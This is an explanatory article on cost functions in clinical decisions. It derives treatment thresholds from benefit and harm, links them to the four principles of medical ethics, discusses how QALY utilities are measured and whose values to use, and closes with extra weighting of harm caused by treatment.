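# Cost functions for clinical decisions: combining medical ethics and money

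## How a cost function turns a risk estimate into a treatment choice

In clinical decision-making, a cost function is a rule that assigns a number to each combination of action and outcome, with higher numbers for worse results. Economists usually use a utility function and computer scientists a reward function, which are the same except that higher numbers are better. With a cost function and an estimate of a patient's risk, a clinician can calculate the expected costs of treating and of not treating. The expected cost of an action is the sum of the costs of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The action with the lower expected cost is the better choice. The risk estimate comes from examinations, tests and statistical models, while the cost function comes from judgements about how bad the outcomes are, which can draw on medical ethics, what patients want and money.

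Two clinicians can agree about a patient's risk and still make different treatment choices. Suppose both put the chance of disease at 8% and know what the treatment does. One prescribes because she is more concerned about the damage the disease would do if untreated, while the other holds off because he is more concerned about side effects in someone who is probably healthy. They agree on the facts but value the outcomes differently, so another test will not resolve their disagreement unless it changes the risk estimate a lot.

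Medical guidelines often leave this valuation unstated. For example, the major guidelines on preventing vein clots in hospital patients recommend blood thinners only for those at "high risk", without giving a probability. In *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 214 physicians at the Cleveland Clinic's hospitals what probability of a clot they would call high. The answers ranged from 1% to 10%, with a median of 5%. The physicians also said how many patients they would be willing to treat to prevent one clot, and these answers ranged from 1 to 1,000, after the researchers excluded two larger ones. Some of this spread probably reflects confusion about probabilities. In an earlier version of the study, Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared each physician's two answers and found practically no correlation between them (r = −0.05).

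Eye specialists vary in a similar way. In *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, Boland and Lehmann (2010) showed 56 specialists the same 50 simulated patients with raised eye pressure. From each specialist's recommendations, they calculated the risk at which that specialist switched from watching to treating. The average threshold was a 23% chance of glaucoma within five years. The most common values lay between 10% and 20%, but some specialists would have treated almost everyone and three recommended treatment for nobody. The specialists did not see the calculated risks, so a low threshold could mean that a doctor fears glaucoma more than others do or that the doctor overestimates how likely it is.

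### The four principles

The best-known account of what clinicians owe their patients is principlism, which the American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). It has four principles. Beneficence is the duty to do good. *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* summarises it as including preventing and removing harm, and weighing an action's possible goods against its possible harms. Non-maleficence is the duty not to cause harm. Respect for autonomy is the duty to honour the patient's decisions, which requires clinicians to make sure that the patient understands the relevant information and decides without controlling pressure. Justice is the duty to distribute benefits and burdens fairly, for instance when two patients need the same bed.

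Beauchamp and Childress deliberately do not rank the four principles. Each is prima facie binding, meaning that it holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the case at hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics* adds that the principles have no lexical ordering, in which a higher principle would always win, however little was at stake for it. *Principled effects* also notes that there is no hierarchy and that, for Beauchamp and Childress, all four principles apply in every case. When they conflict, the clinician has to balance them. Beauchamp and Childress give an example, retold in *Compassionate Principlism*, of a physician who has promised to take her son to the library when a patient needs her to stay late. She considers how urgent the library trip is, whether they could go later and whether a colleague could cover for her. If the patient is likely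 to die without her, her duty to the patient outweighs her promise.

Raanan Gillon, who presented the approach to British doctors in *Medical ethics* (1994), has given a reason for leaving conflicts between principles to judgement. In a 2022 talk published by the Society of Apothecaries (2023), Gillon borrowed Kant's argument that a rule for judging between conflicting principles would need another rule for applying it, and so on without end. A cost function settles conflicts between benefit and harm by rule, but it can still leave room for the judgement this argument requires. A clinician or a committee can first balance the principles without a rule, then write the result down as numbers so that the next thousand similar patients get consistent treatment. Deciding whether those patients are similar enough takes further judgement, which no cost function can supply.

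Some bioethicists rank the principles. Diego Gracia, for example, gives non-maleficence and justice absolute precedence over beneficence and autonomy. *Limits of life and ethical imperatives* applies this ranking to infants born at 22 weeks, and concludes that the duty not to inflict useless pain on the child comes before the family's wish to do everything possible. Taken literally in a cost function, absolute precedence would give harm an infinite weight, and no treatment with side effects would be worth giving. The word "useless" avoids this by limiting the rule to harms that bring no benefit. Ordinary treatments help some patients and hurt others, so somebody still has to decide how much harm a given benefit is worth.

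### Four outcomes and one threshold

The simplest clinical decision is whether to treat a patient who may be sick or well. The cost function assigns a number to each of the four possible outcomes. The table below gives invented numbers for an invented disease, which stay fixed from here on so that the effect of each change to the cost function is easy to see. Each number is a loss compared with a well patient who gets no treatment, measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, or a longer time in worse health that is worth the same.

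| QALYs lost | Patient is sick | Patient is well |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Not treated | 2.0 | 0 |

A sick patient loses 2.0 QALYs without treatment and 0.5 with it. A well patient loses 0.1 QALY to side effects and inconvenience if the clinician treats, and nothing otherwise.

The clinician does not know which column the patient belongs in, only the probability p that the patient is sick. The expected loss with treatment is 0.5p + 0.1(1 − p), and without treatment it is 2.0p. Treatment is better when the first is smaller than the second. Collecting the terms for sick patients on one side and those for well patients on the other turns this into

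1.5p > 0.1(1 − p).

The 1.5 is what a sick patient gains from treatment (2.0 − 0.5). Call it B, for benefit. The 0.1 is what a well patient loses from treatment. Call it H, for harm. In general, then, the clinician should treat when

pB > (1 − p)H.

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives pB > H − pH, and moving pH to the left gives p(B + H) > H. The point where the two sides are equal is the treatment threshold:

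p* = H / (B + H).

With B = 1.5 and H = 0.1, the threshold is 0.1/1.6, or 6.25%. A patient with a 5% risk can expect to lose 0.12 QALY with treatment and 0.10 without, so not treating is better. At a 10% risk, the expected losses are 0.14 with treatment and 0.20 without, so treatment is better. At the threshold, the benefits and harms of treatment are equal. Among sixteen patients with a 6.25% risk, on average one is sick and fifteen are well. If all sixteen are treated, the sick patient gains 1.5 QALYs and the other fifteen lose 0.1 each, which is also 1.5 in total.

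Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, two American physicians, introduced this calculation to medicine in 1975. They defined B and H as differences between pairs of outcomes, as above, for cases where no further test is available (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, *The threshold model revisited*, 2018). Their second paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), covered cases where a test is available. There are then two thresholds: the clinician should withhold treatment without testing below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and order the test in between. In computer science, Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the same single threshold for any program that sorts cases into two classes, using credit card fraud and bank loans as examples. Elkan noted that the costs do not have to be in money and could equally measure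 wasted time or the severity of an illness.

### The cost ratio

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by H gives p* = 1/(1 + B/H), so the threshold depends only on the cost ratio, B/H. This ratio is the cost of failing to treat a patient who needs treatment, divided by the cost of treating one who does not. In the running example, the ratio is 15 and the threshold is 1/16. Making both costs ten times as large would not change the threshold.

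Elkan shows that the table's four costs can be reduced to one number. Multiplying every cell by the same positive number changes only the unit, and adding the same amount to every cell changes only the starting point, so neither affects any decision. Dividing the running example's table by 0.1 gives 5 and 1 in the top row and 20 and 0 in the bottom row. The choice of unit and starting point fixes the 1 and the 0, and the threshold then depends only on the difference between the 20 and the 5, which is 15. This makes a cost function easier to design, because people who cannot agree on how many QALYs a disease takes away may still agree that missing it is about fifteen times as bad as treating someone who doesn't have it.

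*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto et al., 2021) gives an invented example with a lower ratio. A doctor deciding which patients should get chemotherapy for a possible cancer consults experts and others with a stake in the decision, and concludes that an untreated cancer is four times as bad as unnecessary chemotherapy. The threshold for treatment is then 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If one patient in a group of ten has cancer, treating everyone has a cost of 9 for the nine unnecessary courses, while treating no one has a cost of 4 for the missed cancer, so the doctor should leave the group untreated. If two patients in a group of eight have cancer, treating everyone has a cost of 6 and treating no one has a cost of 8, so the doctor should treat the group.

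We can also work backwards from a clinician's treatment threshold to the cost ratio it implies. If a clinician treats everyone above a risk t and no one below it, the implied cost of missing a case, divided by the cost of treating someone without the disease, is (1 − t)/t. *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* puts the treatment threshold of the clinicians it studied at a 62.8% probability of flu. This implies a ratio of about 0.6, as if these clinicians considered treating someone without flu a worse error than leaving someone with flu untreated. This interpretation assumes that they were minimising some cost and that they acted on the probabilities they gave. Neither assumption is certain, because they were answering questions about hypothetical patients.

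The two clinicians who agreed on a risk of 8% can now say where they differ. If both accept the table above, the threshold is 6.25% and both should treat. If one of them puts the loss to a well patient at 0.2 QALY instead of 0.1, that clinician's cost ratio is 7.5 and the threshold rises to 11.8%, so leaving the patient untreated is the consistent choice for that clinician.

Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, asked people for the ratio more or less directly. Postgraduate students with clinical experience listed the harms of acting when no action was needed and the harms of failing to act when it was. Each student then divided 100 points among all the harms on the list. The share given to the harms of needless action is the student's threshold, H/(B + H). Someone with the values in the running example would give those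 harms 6.25 points. Nobody had to estimate a patient's risk, so this method avoids the doubt about the glaucoma study. Four groups that considered treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis had average thresholds a little above 50%, but individuals still differed widely. Two groups that considered when to switch HIV patients to second-line drugs arrived at 24% and, after a second round of weighing, 42%, though each group had drawn up its own list of harms. When tuberculosis students judged written patient cases instead, their answers implied a threshold of about 36%, well below the one they reached by weighing harms in the abstract. It is not obvious which of these two figures a hospital should treat as the students' real values.

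A prediction model can use a cost ratio that nobody deliberately chose. Many models are built to maximize accuracy, the share of cases they get right. Accuracy counts a missed disease and an unnecessary treatment as one error each, so it is a cost function with a ratio of 1 and a threshold of 50%. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms apply this threshold implicitly. For the invented disease, it would leave a patient with a 30% risk untreated, with an expected loss of 0.60 QALY, against 0.22 with treatment. The problem is worse for rare diseases. Elkan describes how a common type of decision-tree program, when nearly all its examples belong to one class, often trims itself down to a single rule that puts everyone in that class. Such a program can be highly accurate but of no use to a doctor. Elkan advises training the program on the data as they are, having it report probabilities,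 and then using the costs to set the threshold. This keeps the risk estimate separate from the valuation of outcomes, so a hospital can change its values without retraining the program.

Another popular measure, the Youden index, selects the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity (the share of sick patients the model flags) and specificity (the share of well patients it does not flag). It also implies a cost ratio. Because the two shares count equally, one missed patient in a small sick group weighs as much as many false alarms in a large well group, so the implied ratio is the number of well patients for each sick one. Among the 47,889 hospital patients that Mittman and colleagues studied, 501 had a clot, or about 95 patients without a clot for each one with it. That ratio corresponds to a threshold of about 1%, and the index gave 0.9%. This threshold reflects how rare clots are and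 takes no account of how bad a clot, or a bleed from the blood thinner, would be.

Researchers usually design clinical trials to allow a 5% chance of declaring a new treatment better when it is not, and a 10 to 20% chance of missing one that is. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, objects that statistical theory gives no reason to tolerate one error more than the other, and that the convention does not account for how much patients lose from either error.

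### Where the formula applies

The formula relies on an accurate cost table, and the most common mistake in building one is to measure different cells from different starting points. Elkan found an example in a set of German loan data. Its table gives refusing a loan a cost of 0 if the applicant would have defaulted and 1 if the applicant would have repaid, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. That table happens to lead to the right loan decisions, and only the total costs it gives are wrong. In a clinical table, the same mistake can change the treatment decision. Someone might enter a loss of 0 for treating a sick patient, because treatment is the correct decision, and a loss of 2.0 QALYs for leaving the patient untreated. This omits the 0.5 QALY that the patient loses even with treatment, so B becomes 2.0 instead of 1.5 and the threshold drops from 6.25% to 4.8%.

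The formula also depends on an assumption about what treatment does. Manski describes two situations in which a single threshold is enough. In the first, treatment does not affect whether the patient has or gets the disease but makes the disease less severe. The running example is of this kind, and Manski's result for it is H/(B + H) in different notation. In the second, treatment always prevents the disease, so a patient who would have become sick loses 0.1 QALY, like any other treated patient without the disease. B rises to 1.9, and the threshold for the invented disease would be 5%. Many real treatments lower the chance of disease without eliminating it. The clinician then needs the probability of disease both with and without treatment, and has to compare the two expected costs in full.

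An analyst can count the same event twice when the diagnosis is itself the event that treatment should prevent. Djulbegovic and colleagues use the example of patients who have had one clot and might have another. Doctors diagnose a recurrence only when a scan shows a new clot, so an analyst who treats the new clot as the disease, with some probability, and also as a loss in the table counts it twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues propose treating the patient's tendency to form clots as a disease that is certainly present, and asking how high the risk of a new clot must be before treatment does more good than harm. The answer is the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of clots that treatment prevents. If a blood thinner causes a serious bleed in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots, and a bleed is as bad as a clot, the threshold is 2.5%. This threshold is never higher than the classic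 one, and they suggest that the difference may help to explain why doctors' decisions depart from the classic formula.

The threshold does not depend on how common the disease is in a group, and this can produce results that look unfair. In the chemotherapy example of Bakalar and colleagues, 26% of the women and 22% of the men have cancer, and the same 20% threshold minimises the cost for both. It leaves 43% of the men's cancers untreated but only 22% of the women's, because more of the men with cancer are in the low-risk categories. Closing this gap would mean treating more men below the threshold or fewer women above it, and either change would make one group worse off without helping the other. Bakalar and colleagues conclude that different thresholds are appropriate when the costs differ, for instance if the cancer is more aggressive in women. This conclusion assumes that total cost is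 the right thing to minimise. Someone who thinks that justice includes equal chances of having one's cancer treated would reject that assumption, and calculations with B and H cannot settle the disagreement.

Costs can also differ between patients. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that withholding treatment is worse for a severely ill patient than for a mildly ill one, and that the threshold also shifts with how much weight individual clinicians and informed patients give to the risks and benefits. A patient who dreads side effects has a larger H than the table shows, and using that larger value is one straightforward way to include respect for autonomy in the calculation.

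### What the formula leaves open

The formula takes B and H as given, and for the invented disease they are assumptions. For a real disease, somebody has to measure how much sick patients gain from treatment and how much well patients lose, using one scale for outcomes as different as a week of nausea and a missed cancer. Somebody also has to decide whose valuation of those outcomes to use.

It is also unclear whether harm from treatment should count extra. The table counts 0.1 QALY lost to a drug the same as 0.1 QALY lost to a disease. Beauchamp and Childress might object, because they describe duties not to injure others as "more stringent than our duties to benefit others" (quoted in *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*). If they are right, H should be larger than the health loss alone. Side effects in treated sick patients should also count extra, but the table does not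 show how much of those patients' 0.5 QALY loss comes from the drug.

The table does not include money. Treatment uses drugs and staff time whether or not the patient is sick, and a hospital that wants to count these costs has to put a price on health or find a rule that keeps health and money separate. In *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records*, a study of models that predict deaths in intensive care, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2020) listed cost functions based on both quantified medical ethics and money as future work.

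How much the answers matter depends on the patient's risk. Someone with a 40% risk of the invented disease should get treatment under any cost ratio above 1.5, so most disputes about ethics or prices would not change the decision. For someone with a 7% risk, the ratio has to be above 13, and a modest change in H reverses the choice. In the decision model that Mittman and colleagues used for blood clots, preventive treatment improves health on balance for patients with a risk of at least 0.3%. Including money in the model, at $100,000 per QALY, raises the threshold to 1.0%. Every patient in their hospitals is "high risk" under the first threshold, but only 30% are under the second. How sensitive other treatment decisions are depends on how many patients have risks between the competing thresholds.

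## Beneficence as a measured quantity of health

Replacing the invented B and H with real numbers requires measuring the patient's good. In *Health Technologies and Impermissible Delays*, Rosenqvist, Dustler and Brännmark (2025) argue that the strength of the moral reasons for adopting a medical technology corresponds to the size of its expected benefit to patients, and that people with very different ethical theories can accept this. If a larger benefit gives a proportionally stronger reason, beneficence needs a unit. Health economists usually use the QALY, which they calculate by multiplying years of life by a utility, a number for the health in those years that is 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. Most of the difficulty lies in measuring the utility, since years are easy to count.

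### From a choice to a number

Researchers work out utilities from people's choices because most people can choose between two options, but few can put a number on frequent headaches. In the standard gamble, an interviewer asks a person to choose between living in some state of ill health for certain and taking a gamble that gives full health with probability p and immediate death otherwise. The interviewer changes p until the person cannot choose, which means that the two options have the same expected utility. The gamble's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the state of ill health also has a utility of p. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* gives the example of someone who cannot choose when the better outcome has a probability of 0.8. For this person, the state has a utility of 0.8.

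The time trade-off compares lengths of life and involves no probabilities. The interviewer describes, for example, ten years with frequent headaches followed by death, and looks for the number of years in full health that the person considers just as good. Someone who settles on seven would give up three years of life to be rid of the headaches. If full health has a utility of 1 and living with the headaches has a utility of u, then 10u = 7 × 1, and u is 0.7. Interviewers find the number of years through a series of choices, varying the length of the healthy life between high and low values until the person has no preference, as *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers* describes.

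To calculate QALYs, an analyst multiplies the utility of each health state by the years spent in it and adds the results. Two years at 0.7 followed by five at 0.9 come to 1.4 + 4.5, or 5.9 QALYs. In the running example, the untreated illness lasts ten years and has a utility of 0.80, so a sick patient gets 8 QALYs instead of 10. This is the loss of 2.0 in the cost table. A person would give the illness this utility if they rated ten years with it as equal to eight healthy years, or if they would accept a 20% risk of death to be rid of it.

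Multiplying a health state's utility by its duration assumes that every year counts the same, however far away it is, and that a state is equally bad whether it lasts a month or a lifetime. In *The time horizon matters*, a British study, Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015) asked members of the public to value three states of osteoarthritis over ten years and again over their own life expectancy. The utilities tended to be lower over life expectancy, but would have been the same over both periods if the assumptions held exactly.

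### Value sets

Interviewing every patient this way would take too long, so most analysts combine a short questionnaire with a value set, a formula that converts the answers to a utility. The EQ-5D-5L questionnaire covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels, from no problems to extreme ones, giving 3,125 possible states. The current British value set comes from time trade-off interviews with 1,200 adults, covering 102 of these states (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026, *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*). Each person valued ten, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary from ISPOR, a health economics society. A statistical model supplied the utilities of the other states. The worst state has a utility of −0.567, which is negative because the public on average considers it worse than being dead.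 NICE, which advises the English health service on which treatments to use, adopted the set for its standard analyses from 27 August 2026 (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026, *EQ-5D population norms for England*).

### How far the methods disagree

If utilities were a stable property of health states, the standard gamble and the time trade-off would give the same number. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, tested this with 97 students in Rotterdam, who valued the same three states both ways. The average utilities were:

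| Health state | Time trade-off | Standard gamble | Time trade-off, corrected | Standard gamble, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight problems with mobility and usual activities | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.492 | 0.506 |
| Moderate problems with mobility, slight problems with usual activities and pain | 0.605 | 0.706 | 0.442 | 0.456 |
| Severe pain, moderate problems with mobility and usual activities, slight problems with self-care | 0.390 | 0.518 | 0.279 | 0.319 |

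The corrected columns account for two habits. People tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, and to overweight small probabilities. Both habits make a small chance of death in the standard gamble look worse, so people demand better odds, which raises the utility. The dislike of losses also makes people reluctant to give up years in the time trade-off. Lipman and colleagues used separate questions to measure these habits in each student, along with how the value of extra years changes with their number. When they recalculated the utilities, the remaining gaps between the methods were no longer statistically significant.

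The corrected numbers are hard to believe, though, because they imply that slight problems with walking and daily activities halve the value of a year. The official Dutch value set gives the same state a value of 0.876. Over ten years, the loss is 1.2 QALYs by the Dutch set and about 5 by the corrected student answers. *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off* reports that correction also lowered utilities in a sample of the general public, and concludes that it is an open question whether to correct for the dislike of losses at all.

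Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin (2010), in *Health Utility Bias*, give some grounds for using the time trade-off as it is. They pooled 27 studies in which people also rated the same states on a simple scale. Standard gamble utilities were higher than the ratings by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while time trade-off utilities were about equal to them. Doctor and colleagues suggest that the biases in the time trade-off largely cancel out, since some push utilities up and another pushes them down. Their argument depends on the ratings being right on average. Any single rating shifts with the other states on the list, and they assume that these shifts even out over many studies.

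The difference between the methods affects a treatment threshold less than the table suggests. The students' standard gamble answers imply losses 21 to 26% smaller than their time trade-off answers do, but if every loss in the running example shrinks by a quarter, the threshold stays at 6.25%. The threshold can change if an analyst mixes methods, taking the utility of the illness from a time trade-off study and the utility of the side effects from a standard gamble study. H might then be 0.075 instead of 0.1, which would lower the threshold to 4.8%.

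The choice of value set can matter more. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) recalculated 39 past NICE decisions, replacing the value set from the 1990s with the new British one and changing nothing else in the models. The QALYs gained rose by an average of 12.5% for cancer drugs and fell by 37.5% for non-cancer treatments that improve health without lengthening life. The new set gives most health states a higher utility but has a narrower range, so an extra year in poor health counts for more and an improvement in health counts for less.

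In the running example, both the illness and the side effects reduce quality of life, so shrinking both losses by the same proportion would again leave the threshold unchanged. But for a cancer drug that adds months of life and causes side effects, the new set would increase the benefit and reduce the harm, so the threshold for giving it would fall.

Even two value sets for the same questionnaire can give the sickest patients different scores. Cheng and colleagues applied the new British set and an older English one to the same 7,169 survey responses. The overall averages were almost identical, at 0.891 and 0.885, but among people who described their health as very bad, the averages were 0.243 and 0.313. They point out that no outside standard could show which set is more accurate.

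### Patients, the public and clinicians

Value sets come from the public, most of whom have never been in the health states they value. The largest comparison of public and patient valuations is a meta-analysis by Peeters and Stiggelbout, included in Peeters (2011), *Mind the gap*. It pooled 30 studies in which patients and other people valued health states directly. Patients gave utilities that were 0.05 higher with the time trade-off and 0.04 higher with a rating scale, but the difference of 0.01 with the standard gamble was not significant.

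These averages come mostly from studies in which patients valued a written description, as the public did. The gap was much larger in the three time trade-off studies where patients valued their own health. Their utilities were 0.24 higher than other people's, compared with 0.02 higher when both groups valued descriptions. Three studies are not many, but the newer *Patient versus general population health state valuations* also found higher values among patients. In it, 483 people with low back pain valued their own health at 0.731 on average, while public values for their health gave 0.632.

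Clinicians' values for health states may be closer to patients' values than the public's are. In the rating-scale studies that Peeters pooled, the public's values were 0.07 lower than patients', while those of professionals and proxies, such as relatives, did not differ significantly from patients'. Peeters thinks this is probably because professionals and proxies have experience with patients. However, only six comparisons included either group, and individual doctors can be far from the average, as the spread among the glaucoma specialists showed.

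Not everyone accepts that patients and the public really disagree. An earlier meta-analysis by Dolders and colleagues found no difference. Peeters attributes this partly to the analysis treating several values from the same people as independent. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, think most of the differences more likely come from measurement methods. The difference may also be reversed for mental illness, since *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* cites evidence that people who have had mental health problems give such states lower values than the public does.

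An analyst therefore cannot convert public values into patients' values by adding a fixed amount. In the running example, adding 0.05 to the utility of the untreated illness, and changing nothing else, would reduce the annual loss to 0.15 and raise the threshold to 9.1%. Adding 0.24 would raise that utility above the utility of full health.

### The average or this patient

NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) states that utilities should come from a representative sample of the British public. This rule is for decisions about which treatments the health service offers to everyone. When a clinician treats one patient, respect for autonomy is a reason to use that patient's own values. Dowie, Kaltoft and Rajput (2026), in *Enhancing Patient Participation in Co-Productive Decision-Making With Personal Value Sets*, argue that a decision is centred on the patient only if it uses that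 patient's utilities. They cite a British study in which characteristics such as age, religion and having children together explained 8% of the variance in people's preferences about health. A separate value set for each age group or religion would therefore be a poor guide to what any one member wants.

Suppose a patient at risk of the invented disease feels the untreated illness as a loss of 0.10 a year, half the average, and agrees with the rest of the cost table. Ten years of untreated illness would then be a loss of 1.0 QALY, so B = 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the threshold is 0.1/0.6 = 16.7% instead of 6.25%. If this patient has a 10% risk, the expected loss is 0.14 QALY with treatment and 0.10 without, so the patient is better off untreated. With average values, the same patient should get treatment. The patient might also feel the illness that remains after treatment half as strongly, which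 would reduce the loss in that cell from 0.5 to 0.25. The threshold would then be 11.8%, and treatment would still be the worse choice.

To use such values, a clinician has to learn them first. Schneider, van Hout and colleagues (2022), in *The Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) tool*, built an online survey in which people weigh the dimensions and levels of the EQ-5D-5L directly. It took 50 British participants about seven minutes each. The personal value sets correctly predicted 80% of the choices the same people made between pairs of health states, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

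Dowie and colleagues have simplified this survey into a spreadsheet for use during a consultation, but have not yet tested it in a trial. Their example is a patient with severe depression (a loss of 0.20), moderate problems with self-care (0.12), and slight problems with pain (0.03) and usual activities (0.02), which gives a utility of 0.63. The clinician expects a talking therapy to reduce the depression to moderate, which would raise the utility to 0.69. Medication would relieve the depression more, but its side effects would bring the utility down to 0.60, slightly below its current level.

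One of the questions is whether the patient would rather be dead than in the worst possible state. The patient in the example very strongly prefers death. If the patient very strongly preferred to live, the same therapy would raise the utility from 0.80 to 0.83, a gain of 0.03 instead of 0.06. Dowie and colleagues expect the smaller gain to appeal less. But this answer scales all the patient's losses by the same factor, so it cannot change which of the three options is best or a threshold that depends only on the quality of life. The answer does matter when one of the options carries a risk of death, or when somebody compares the gain with money.

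It also makes averages harder to interpret. Averaging utilities assumes that the difference between death and full health is worth the same to everyone, and Cheng and colleagues mention recent critiques of using stated preferences to make such comparisons between people.

The case for averages is stronger where individual answers are unreliable. Of the 97 students in the Rotterdam study, 29 gave at least one health state a lower utility than another that was worse on at least one dimension and better on none. Such errors partly cancel out in an average of a thousand people, but a patient has only one set of answers. Dowie and colleagues expect the clinician and patient to vary the answers, see how the result changes, and revise them. The result is still advice, which the patient can reject.

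### What a utility can miss

A person's good includes more than health. A violinist who can no longer play because of a tremor might report slight problems with usual activities, and the value set would score this the same as slight trouble with housework. One response is to measure more, as with the EQ-HWB-S, a newer questionnaire described in *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*. Its nine dimensions include loneliness, exhaustion and control, but they produce almost two million possible states, so researchers have to estimate its values from a tiny fraction of them. Rosenqvist and colleagues instead count only clinically relevant effects and accept that other things matter morally too. This is reasonable for a screening programme, but for the violinist's treatment it would leave out the main reason for having it. The violinist's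 own utilities could include that reason.

Adding up QALYs also assumes that people are risk-neutral about years of life. An even chance of ten more healthy years counts as five QALYs, the same as five years for certain, although many people would prefer the certain five. Lipman and colleagues found that the value of extra years typically grows more slowly than their number, roughly as the number to the power of 0.787. For someone with this curve who neither overweights nor underweights the probability, the even chance is worth only about 4.1 certain years. An analyst can use such a curve in the calculation in place of plain years. The standard gamble also captures some of a person's attitude to risk, but mixes it into the utility of the health state. Neither approach settles whether a strong dislike of losses is an error to remove or a value to respect. Correcting for it gives a better guide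 to the patient's good if it is an error, but replaces the patient's judgement with the analyst's if it is part of what the patient wants.

Adaptation may partly explain why patients rate their own health higher than the public does. People get used to an illness, and those who only imagine it usually do not allow for this. A cost function can include adaptation by using different utilities for different years. A loss of 0.20 a year for the first two years and 0.075 a year for the next eight adds up to 1.0 QALY, the same as a steady loss of 0.10 a year over all ten. Whether adaptation has really made the loss smaller is a harder, moral question, because an interviewer who records only the final utility cannot tell how a patient adapted. Patients who find new ways to do what they care about really do lose less. But when patients adapt by giving up hope of doing it, the smaller recorded loss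 makes treatment look less worthwhile because the illness has already taken so much from them.

Preferences can also rest on poor information. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* notes that members of the public have less information than patients when they imagine a state of ill health. Rowen and colleagues partly addressed this by excluding values that participants said they would reconsider, but this keeps mistakes that participants were confident about. Using the patient's own utilities does not avoid the problem. In the running example, the patient does not yet know whether the disease is present and may never have felt its effects, so the loss of 0.10 a year is a forecast. The patient could improve it by hearing from people in their first months with the disease and people who have had it for years, then answering the questions again. If the estimate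 rose from 0.10 to 0.15 a year, the threshold would fall from 16.7% to 9.1%, and a patient with a 10% risk would have reason to accept the treatment.

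## Non-maleficence as extra weight on harm caused by treatment

The calculations so far treat a QALY lost to a drug as no worse than a QALY lost to a disease. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give an example of what this can miss. Half the people with a certain disease die if they get no treatment. Drug A cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Drug B cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients survive, so the two are equally good under a cost function that depends only on survival. But everyone who dies after taking drug A would have died anyway, while half of the people killed by drug B, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically prefer drug A, which is plausible, though they cite no study for it.

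### Comparing patients with their untreated selves

Richens and colleagues start from a definition that they describe as the most widely accepted in philosophy: an action harms a person if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it. The size of the harm is the difference. Suppose a patient gets utility U(a) from an action, and would have got U(d) from some default action, such as no treatment. Then

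harm = max(0, U(d) − U(a)) and benefit = max(0, U(a) − U(d)).

This is called counterfactual harm, because U(d) describes something that did not happen. Across many patients, the average benefit minus the average harm equals the gain in expected utility, so ordinary decision theory gives the two equal weight. Richens and colleagues propose choosing the action with the highest value of

expected benefit − w × expected harm,

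where w is the harm weight. In their notation, w is 1 plus a number they call harm aversion. Drug A saves 30% of patients and harms none. Drug B saves 40% and harms 10%. The two tie at a weight of 1, but at a weight of 2 drug A scores 0.30 and drug B only 0.20.

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, build the same idea into a table for outcomes such as survival. The table divides patients into four types, and each cell gives the gain from treating that type instead of not treating them.

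| | Would survive untreated | Would die untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Would survive with treatment | −c | G − c |
| Would die with treatment | −L − c | −c |

G is the value of saving a patient, L is the loss from killing one, and c is the cost of the treatment itself. Ben-Michael and colleagues interpret "do no harm" as meaning that L is larger than G, so the harm weight is L/G. If G is 1 and c is 0, the value of treating a group is b − wh, where b is the share of patients whom treatment saves and h the share whom it kills. The difference in survival that a trial measures is b − h. Calling this difference τ, the value becomes

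τ − (w − 1)h.

The harm weight therefore works as a penalty on the ordinary treatment effect, and the penalty grows with the share of patients whom the treatment kills.

A hospital could seek the same result more simply by assigning a higher cost to any death that follows drug B. That cost would depend only on the treatment and the observed outcome. Richens and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that for any function of these two alone, there is some change in how the treatments work after which maximising the function causes needless harm. The proof assumes their definition of harm, so it gives no reason to accept that definition.

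### A harm weight of 3 in the running example

In the running example, a sick patient gains 1.5 QALYs from treatment and a well patient loses 0.1. If every sick patient gains, only the well patients suffer counterfactual harm. The harm weight then multiplies H and leaves B alone:

p* = wH / (B + wH).

A weight of 3 raises the threshold from 6.25% to 16.7% (0.3/1.8) and lowers the cost ratio from 15 to 5. A weight of 2 would give a threshold of 11.8%, and a weight of 10 would give 40%.

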